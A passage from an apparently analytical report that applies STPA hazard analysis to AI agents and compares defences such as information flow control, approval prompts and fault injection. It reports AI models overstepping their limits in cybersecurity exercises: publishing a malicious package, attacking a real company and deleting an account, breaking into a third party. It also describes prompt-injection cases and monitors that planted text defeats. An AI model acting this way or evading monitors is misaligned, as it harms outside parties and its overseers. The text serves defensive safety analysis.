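Doshi and colleagues start with the hazards of a calendar agent and derive rules that software could enforce. The agent resolves clashes after each change to a user's calendar, using tools that list events, update an event and send email. In their example, the user books a noon appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment.

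Nobody attacked the agent, and every tool did its job. The private detail came from one tool and left through another.

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by listing the people affected, what each of them values, and the losses that follow if they don't get it. The user values privacy, and the other attendees value timely news. This gives two requirements:

- **REQ1:** Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it.
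- **REQ2:** Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly tells all the other attendees.

A program can't judge what is "essential" or "private", so Doshi and colleagues turn each requirement into a specification:

- **SPEC1:** All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from them is at least as private. An email must not contain data that are private from its recipient, although the user can confirm or change a privacy label.
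- **SPEC2:** Every call to update an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee.

SPEC1 would stop the leak without relying on medical knowledge. Bob isn't attending the appointment, so the software treats its title as private from him, whether it is "STD treatment" or "haircut". A second language model checking outgoing emails would stop the leak only if it classified the title as sensitive.

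The two specifications pull in opposite directions, much like C-3 and C-4, since one restricts emails and the other requires them. Doshi and colleagues handle this with four tiers of enforcement. They apply equally well to the refund agent:

| Tier | Calendar agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: always refuse | Private details go into an email to someone who may not see them | A refund takes the total above what the customer paid |
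| Mustlist: always require | Each attendee gets an email after a change | Each request ends in a refund, a refusal or a transfer |
| Allowlist: permit without asking | The first notification to each attendee after a change | A refund of up to 50 euros for a parcel that the courier marked as lost, if the other checks pass |
| Confirmation: ask a person | The email would include private information | The customer reports that an earlier refund never arrived |

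The developer can choose how strict to be. Doshi and colleagues mention one cautious option, which is to block all email after the agent has listed the user's events. That would prevent the leak, but an agent that has to list events to find a clash could then never email anyone about the change. Their other options include hiding unrelated events from the model and using approved email templates.

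### Labels on tools, and a check in Alloy

Applying these rules requires knowing which data are private and which tools can send data out. Doshi and colleagues propose getting this information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's provider uses MCP to declare what the tool does and how to call it. Providers can already include some descriptive hints, but these are optional, and the standard's guidance is to treat tools as untrusted.

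Doshi and colleagues would require tool labels that cover at least what the tool can do (such as read or write), whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. Software could then block anything marked "private" from reaching a tool marked "external write". A provider could also answer "unsure", which would trigger a confirmation. The scheme depends on honest and competent providers. A company can probably trust labels on tools it built itself, but Doshi and colleagues say an open market would need a further safeguard, such as certification.

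They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Their model contains the agent's steps, its tools and the labelled messages between them. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps, up to a set size, for rule violations. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify people.

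The result proves that the rules prevent the modelled leaks in every sequence within that size. It doesn't cover longer sequences, and it applies to real software only if the labels are correct and the software behaves like the model. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept tool calls, so they could not test it with a working agent.

A similar check on the refund agent could easily miss the double refund. If the analyst's model has a single variable for "refunded", the record can never differ from the actual payment, and the analyser will report that C-1 holds. Alloy searches the model thoroughly, but it can find the double refund only if the analyst knows that records can be late and gives the record and the payment separate variables to allow for the delay.

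### Keeping the customer's text away from the decision

SPEC1 is an example of *information flow control*, in which software labels data by origin or sensitivity and enforces rules on what labelled data may influence. It is useful against attacks like "Refund this order", which contain nothing false. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from what influences an action, even when the content looks harmless.

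*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, a Microsoft system with two kinds of label. An integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result:

{Anna, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}

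If an email combined details of Anna's order with details of Ben's, the software would therefore refuse to send it to either of them.

FIDES has two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and its inputs come from trusted data. It may send data only to people allowed to read it. The second rule would also stop the refund agent from sending a customer's name and address to an outside search company.

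The first rule, applied literally, would stop every refund. Anyone can write to the shop, so text from `read_ticket` is untrusted. Once that text is in the model's context, the software can't determine which later decisions the text influenced, so it has to treat them all as untrusted.

FIDES gets around this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. For the refund agent, this could work as follows:

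1. The software stores the customer's message in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and picks one answer from a fixed list: "lost", "damaged", "unwanted" or "other".
3. The planning model sees that answer and looks up the order, which the customer selected after logging in.
4. The software takes the refund amount and the email address from the order record, never from the message.
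5. It checks C-1 to C-3 and pays the refund or passes the case to staff.

An attacker who writes clever instructions can now change only one word. At worst, they can get the answer "lost" in step 2 for a parcel that arrived, which they could also have done by lying. Because the attack is now just a false claim, checking a second source, such as the courier's record, helps again. Cases that don't fit the list go to staff, who will see more of them than before.

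FIDES exempts one-word answers from its strict rule on the grounds that they are too short to contain an instruction. The researchers describe this option but left it out of their main tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

The email needs different rules for its address and its text. FIDES can require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the message, so the agent could quote a customer's complaint back to the customer. But the contents can be unsafe even when the address is correct. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested an agent that uploads reports to an approved service. When planted instructions told it to add a secret to the upload, a check on the destination let the secret through. A further check for complete lines from the secret file preserved all the legitimate work, but two attacks evaded it by sending only the secret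 value instead of the whole line. The tests used one model and tasks that the researchers wrote, but they are why the check for C-3 covers every order in the email as well as the address.

### What the protection costs

In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent. None succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. The same agents also did the benchmark's tasks without any attacks, and completed these percentages:

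| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text lets the agent complete some tasks that the rules would otherwise block, except in travel, where the ordinary agent could use many tools without breaking a rule. FIDES does better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, so the rules block them by design. The refund agent's work is closer to these banking tasks than to the travel bookings.

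A similar system, CaMeL, separates planning from untrusted data more strictly, so its plan can't depend on what the tools return. According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. Companies often make an unprotected agent ask a person before every consequential action, and the benchmark does not count those approvals. The researchers therefore counted the tasks that agents finished without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, finished 59.1%, largely because its planning model receives the labels and rules and can avoid breaking the rules.

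PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the person answers one question instead of ten. But one careless answer then covers all ten tasks. In the AgentDojo tests, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would reject any harmful action they were asked about.

Labels also have to stay with text when the agent copies it. If the agent copies a sentence from a customer's message into the shop's case notes without its label, it may read the sentence next week as a note from staff. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that run commands on a computer. The system tracks which files and websites each command actually uses, and stores labels with the files the command changes. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't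 guarantee safety, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-type work and 22.5 times fewer on a command-line benchmark, but it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. When it ran without approvals, none of the 19 test attacks succeeded.

### Trusted and out of date

Labels record where data came from, not whether it is true. If the order database is an hour behind, it can still show "not refunded" after a refund has been paid. The software labels that record as trusted because it comes from the shop, so the agent breaks no rule by paying the refund again. Every system described above would allow the second refund unless the shop added a separate check for C-1.

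Adding a time to the label helps only if it shows when the database last received refunds from the payment system. The software has the time the agent read the database, which may be later. If the last refunds arrived at 2 p.m. and it is now 2:50, the software can wait or query the payment system directly. Labels also don't prevent misreadings. Kolluri and colleagues say that information flow control can replace human approval for security, but can't rule out a model's own errors.

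**Wrong labels.** No attacks succeeded against FIDES in the benchmark, but that result depended on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a shop has no list of the fields attackers will use. It might label the whole order record as trusted and forget that customers can write delivery notes in it.

Software that infers labels from text is easier to fool. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded attacks through a monitor that checked where values came from. One planted line made the monitor miss 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The line no longer worked once the monitor tied each value to the lookup that produced it. For the refund agent, the software should accept an address as "on file" because `get_order` returned it in the address field, not because the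 words "address on file" appear beside it.

FIDES does not stop people from inferring information from the agent's actions. If the agent asks for a photograph only when the record shows "delivered", a stranger who enters someone else's order number can learn the delivery status from whether it asks. The email requesting the photograph contains no order details, so the labels don't block it. Requiring customers to log in would prevent this leak.

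### When the software asks a person

Several of these designs send doubtful cases to a person. *RTBAS* (2025), another system that tracks labels, asks for confirmation only when an action would break a rule. This reduces the number of questions, which seems very important.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

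Anthropic was promoting that automated check, and the testers may have cared less about the damage because they were not working on their own projects. Shop staff approving real payments might do better. But the decline over a session is a warning for any shop that plans to have staff approve every refund, which could mean more than 300 decisions a day at 10,000 requests a month.

Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own design, a monitoring dashboard they had added to an app that recommends walking trails. When they applied STPA to the dashboard, they saw that nothing ensured anyone would check it regularly or keep responding after too many alerts.

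People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. The shop could ask staff to approve a new refund rule before it takes effect, and to review individual refunds only when two records disagree or a customer reports that an earlier payment never arrived.

Staff also need information that the agent didn't have, or a late order record will mislead them too. The approval screen should show the payment system's entries and the list of store credits, with a warning if either is out of date.

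## Checking whether the analysis was complete

No list exists of the scenarios an analyst missed, so a reviewer cannot check a finished analysis the way staff check a refund against payment records before approving it. The reviewer can still look for gaps in the analysis and test its predictions by introducing faults into a running agent.

### Four checks

1. Every observation appears in the diagram.
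2. Every unsafe control action (UCA) has scenarios in all four classes, or a written reason why a class does not apply.
3. Every feedback scenario explains why the feedback was bad.
4. Every constraint names the part of the system that enforces it, and the information that part relies on.

The reviewer can check the diagram by listing every kind of text that entered the agent's context in a week of logs. For the refund agent, the list would include the shop's case notes. The diagram shows the agent's log going up to staff, but it has no arrow for these notes, which the agent reads when a customer writes again.

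Four UCAs and four classes make 16 scenarios. Each needs a cause with a failure and a cause without one, so the refund agent needs at least 32 causes. Thomas counts "clear exit criteria" among the advantages of this structure, because a reviewer can see which scenarios are missing. For UCA-3, in which the agent sends order details to an address that is not the customer's, the reviewer might expect to find:

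| Class | Example for UCA-3 |
|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The order record gives the right address, but the agent replies to a different one in the message |
| 2. Feedback | The record has no address, and a stranger's message supplies one |
| 3. Control path | The agent names the right address, but the software around it swaps the recipients of two emails |
| 4. Controlled process | The mail system receives the right address, but an old forwarding rule sends a copy to a former employee |

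Classes 3 and 4 are easy to forget with an AI agent, because the model does nothing wrong in either.

"`get_order` wrongly reports the parcel as delivered" fails the third check, but "the courier's drivers mark every remaining parcel as delivered at the end of a shift" passes because the shop can act on it, such as by asking the courier for a photograph of each delivery.

The fourth check can expose a weakness shared by the agent and the software that enforces C-2, the constraint on ineligible refunds. Both read the same order record, so neither catches a wrong delivery status.

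An analyst could pass all four checks with careless answers. A reviewer can use the checks to find where something is missing, but only someone who knows the shop can judge whether a cause is realistic.

### Five incidents

Real incidents offer a test of whether the four classes separate problems that need different repairs.

| Incident | Unsafe control action | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The agent publishes a malicious package when it is connected to the public internet | 1: it discounted correct evidence |
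| Claude Opus 4.7 | The agent attacks a company that has not given permission | 2: nobody had told it which systems it could attack |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent does not end its task when the target is out of reach | 3: it gave the command to stop, but the command did not work |
| Cline's issue bot | The bot carries out a stranger's instructions | 1 for the bot, 3 for Cline's developers |
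| Amazon's outdated wiki | An engineer takes an action that disrupts a service | 2: an AI tool gave the engineer bad advice |

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes the three Claude incidents. All three happened during exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected to the real internet.

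Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company would install a software package that did not exist yet. It published a malicious package under that package's name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The false prompt suggests class 2, but most of the information that followed was correct. Anthropic showed each tool output separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

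Anthropic also replayed the run with edited tool outputs. Stronger evidence of a real network, shown when the model was about to commit to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. However, the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

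An analyst who put this incident in class 2 might have recommended more feedback, which would have changed the model's statements more than its actions. The better remedy was outside the model, in cutting the exercises off from the internet as intended. Anthropic believes this would have prevented all of the incidents.

The incident also shows why a reviewer should ask what information an enforcer relies on. Anthropic later ran the record of the incident through a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model had reasoned that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The nursery's cut-out had the same weakness when it shared a thermometer with the thermostat.

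Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and recognised that the company was real. It assumed that attacking the company was part of the exercise, downloaded user records and deleted an account. The prompt did not specify which systems were in scope.

Replays support putting this case in class 2, because the model lacked information about permission and used that information when given it. The model took some action against the company in about 69% of unedited replays, and in about 67% when Anthropic added evidence that the business was real. The rate fell to 23% when the company's own system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator prohibited access. The model also questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, so an analyst should add a class 1 scenario for an agent that proceeds without asking.

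An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of another mistake in the set-up. It tried to give up seven more times, then broke into a third party's system. The break-in is a separate unsafe control action (UCA) and needs its own scenarios.

A working way to stop might have prevented the break-in. Anthropic tested this on a different, internal model that had also lost its target and attacked outsiders. When the instructions included a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of losing the target.

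Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, used an AI bot to sort the issues (problem reports) that people filed in its public code repository. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that on February 9, 2026, a security researcher disclosed a flaw that allowed attacks through this bot, and that somebody exploited it eight days later. According to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), the attacker put a prompt in an issue's title, and the bot carried it out as an instruction. That gave the attacker the token, a kind of password, for publishing new versions of Cline.

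Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. It contained one added script, which installed a separate AI agent called OpenClaw. About 4,000 people downloaded this version, according to the post that LWN quotes.

The incident involves two control loops. In one, the bot obeyed text from someone with no authority over it, which is class 1 if its input identified the text as only an issue title. In the other, Cline's developers control what the package registry publishes. They gave no command to publish, but the registry received one anyway, which is class 3. Thomas lists forged commands among the causes to consider for that class. An analyst who looked only at the bot might have made it less likely to obey issue titles but left a publishing token exposed to the next malicious message it obeyed.

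The last case, at Amazon, had no attacker. Amazon says that one of several outages in its online shop involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer was the controller, and the AI tool was an intermediate processor, like a second agent that summarises policies for the refund agent.

Under the third check, a scenario that stops at "the advice was inaccurate" is unfinished. A reviewer would ask why the wiki was out of date and why the engineer could not tell. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, but controls that depend on people following guidance are among the weakest on Leveson's scale.

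Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to Amazon's outages. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and the later one did not. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

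### What hindsight can show

All five incidents fit the classes, but this is weak evidence for the method because the classes cover the whole control loop, so almost any incident would fit somewhere. The classes are more useful for pointing to different repairs: a sealed network, a statement of what is in scope, a working stop command. The fit also doesn't show that an analyst would have written these scenarios beforehand. Anthropic employs specialists in testing models, yet says it had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signals about being real and had no solution within its scope. One of Thomas's standard prompts, "What if the agent's inputs conflict?", could have led somebody to such a test, though that is easy to see in hindsight.

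The class also depends on the account of what happened, and that account can change. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said the models had "arguably reasonably" believed they were in a simulation. An analyst reading that would have put Mythos 5 in class 2. Two months later, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

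The UCA didn't have to change. "The agent publishes a malicious package when it is connected to the public internet" is true under both accounts, because it leaves out what the model believed.

Some reports give too little detail to determine the class. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's Kiro coding tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Amazon rejects this description. Even if it is accurate, the class depends on the tool's inputs. The choice belongs in class 1 if they correctly showed that deletion would interrupt a live service, and in class 2 if they did not.

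A fairer test would be to give analysts the design documents from before an incident, without telling them what happened, and count how many write down the scenario that occurred.

### The evidence that STPA finds more

Thomas lists 14 applications of the formal scenario process between 2016 and 2024, in fields including aircraft, cars, nuclear power and software. Thomas reports that in every application, analysts used the process to find critical scenarios that people had previously overlooked. These included flaws in an aircraft control system that had already passed certification, and software flaws caught about a week before they would have caused large outages.

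A hazard analysis should find these kinds of problem, and finding them in systems that had already passed other checks is impressive. But Thomas developed the process and took part in several of the applications, and six of the 14 are theses from MIT, where Thomas works. The list also has no comparison group, and a second team with any method and a few extra weeks might have found something new too. It also doesn't show how many scenarios the process missed.

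*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* compares STPA with fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts consider how each component could fail and what would follow. Researchers at the University of Stuttgart divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). For each task, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to do the analysis and write down the safety requirements that the software should meet.

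| Average result | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70.0% | 63.3% | 40.0% |
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA's differences from the other two methods in requirements and time were statistically significant. Some of STPA's advantage came from the extra time. The students reported 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA but took 23% longer, so they reported about 10% more per minute. They reported about 45% more per minute with STPA than with fault trees.

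The researchers call the first row "recall", which usually means the share of known correct answers that a method finds. Here it means a method's share of all the requirements the students reported with any of the three methods. The three figures add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. In either case, a method scores well by producing a long list, and the score doesn't show how many requirements all three methods missed.

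The results also come from only nine group reports, three for each method, by students with little experience of safety analysis. They are reasonable evidence that STPA helps beginners think of more requirements for software that reads physical sensors, but none of the three systems read free text. At the Loviisa nuclear plant, STPA added little to the existing analysis.

### Putting faults in on purpose

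Fault injection tests an analysis directly. Engineers deliberately introduce a fault and watch what the system does. In a large program they could put faults in millions of places, and an STPA can help them choose which ones to test.

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, did this with RAVEN II, a surgical robot that researchers use. They turned each cause that STPA had identified, such as "incorrect input from the safety processor", into three settings: where in the software to put the fault, when to trigger it, and which values to change. They simulated 45 scenarios with 2,146 injected faults while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement.

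One fault that Alemzadeh and colleagues introduced shows how false feedback can cause the condition it reports. The robot has a separate safety processor that controls the brakes and keeps the robot running only while it receives a regular signal from the control software. They altered the feedback so that the control software wrongly read that the safety processor had made an emergency stop. The software then went into its own emergency stop and ended the regular signal, which caused the safety processor to actually stop the robot. During surgery, that would leave the surgeon with an unresponsive robot.

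The work also found that, in the robot as built, the safety processor received no feedback from the motors and brakes, although the original specification required it to monitor them. An analyst working from the specification would have drawn an arrow for feedback that did not exist, which is a good reason to check diagrams against the running system.

Most of the injected faults had no visible effect, or crashed the system before the software could log everything that happened. Alemzadeh and colleagues also did not compare their method with injecting faults at random. The study shows that STPA can guide fault injection, but not how much using STPA improves the results.

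Anthropic's replays with edited tool outputs apply the same idea to a language model. The shop could test UCA-1, the double refund, in a copy of its systems that uses pretend money. To inject the fault in runs C and D below, the shop changes only the list of earlier refunds in the last `get_order` result the agent receives before it pays.

| Run | Already refunded? | What happens in the test | Correct outcome |
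|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | The record is correct | One refund |
| B | Yes | The record is correct | No second refund |
| C | Yes | The record shows no refund | No second refund |
| D | Yes | The database is down, and the agent gets an empty list | No second refund |
| E | Yes | An early look-up shows no refund, and a later one shows it | No second refund |
| F | No | The software sends the agent's payment request twice | One refund |

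Run A is included because an agent that never paid anyone would pass runs B to E. Runs B and E test for class 1 causes, runs C and D for class 2, and run F for class 3.

The tester should count payments in the test payment system rather than rely on the agent's report, and should separately count the agent's calls to `issue_refund`. In run C the agent can't know about the earlier refund, so it will probably try to pay, and the run tests whether the payment system's limit stops it. In half of the C runs the earlier refund should be store credit, which the limit would miss unless the shop has included it.

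In run E, the tester should vary the number of steps between the correct record and the payment. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The refund agent may likewise stop acting on a correct record after fewer steps than the shop expects.

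If the shop repeats a run 60 times and sees no double refunds, the true rate of that fault in that run is probably below 5% (with 95% confidence). That is enough repeats to find a common problem but not a rare one. Before starting, someone should also confirm that the agent can't reach the real payment and email systems, since Anthropic's incidents began as tests too.

### When an AI tool writes the analysis

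Writing out every scenario is tedious, so analysts increasingly have language models do it. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026) has a model propose the losses, hazards and control structure from a description of the system. Ordinary software then creates an entry for every combination of controller, control action and UCA type, and the model must fill each entry with a UCA or a reason none applies.

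This prevents the model from skipping a type of UCA. But the software creates entries only for the controllers and actions the model has listed. If the model leaves out the refunds staff can issue by hand, the analysis will have no entries for them, and the reviewer will see no blanks to show they are missing.

One hazard the builders found in their own tool, a tampered description, could also distort an analysis of the refund agent. Suppose the shop gives such a tool its payment company's documentation, and someone has added the sentence "Receipts are always accurate and need no further analysis." The model might then leave out the scenario in which a receipt shows success even though the bank rejected the payment. The reviewer relies on the tool's output to decide whether the agent is safe to launch, so the missing scenario is a type A unsafe information flow (UIF) to the reviewer. A description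 that nobody has tampered with could have the same effect if it is two years old.

The tool has safeguards, including one against planted instructions, and the builders recorded which piece of code enforces each. It won't produce a PDF or send an email while its automatic checks show errors, unless an engineer writes down a reason. Those checks look for problems such as vague wording, missing statements of confidence and broken links between items, so a well-written analysis of a false description could pass them all.

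The results also vary with the model. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models arrived at all eight of the builders' rules for governing such tools, and a weaker pair arrived at three. The builders measured this by matching key phrases, which shows that a topic came up but not that the analysis dealt with it well. When they repeated an early experiment with fixed settings, giving the model more rules did not make it cover more of these topics, and it covered the most when it had no rules. The first run had suggested that more rules increased coverage.

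A reviewer can guard against a false description by comparing the diagram with the agent's logs. Someone who edits the payment company's documentation can remove a receipt from the analysis, but the receipt will still be in the log of what the agent read.
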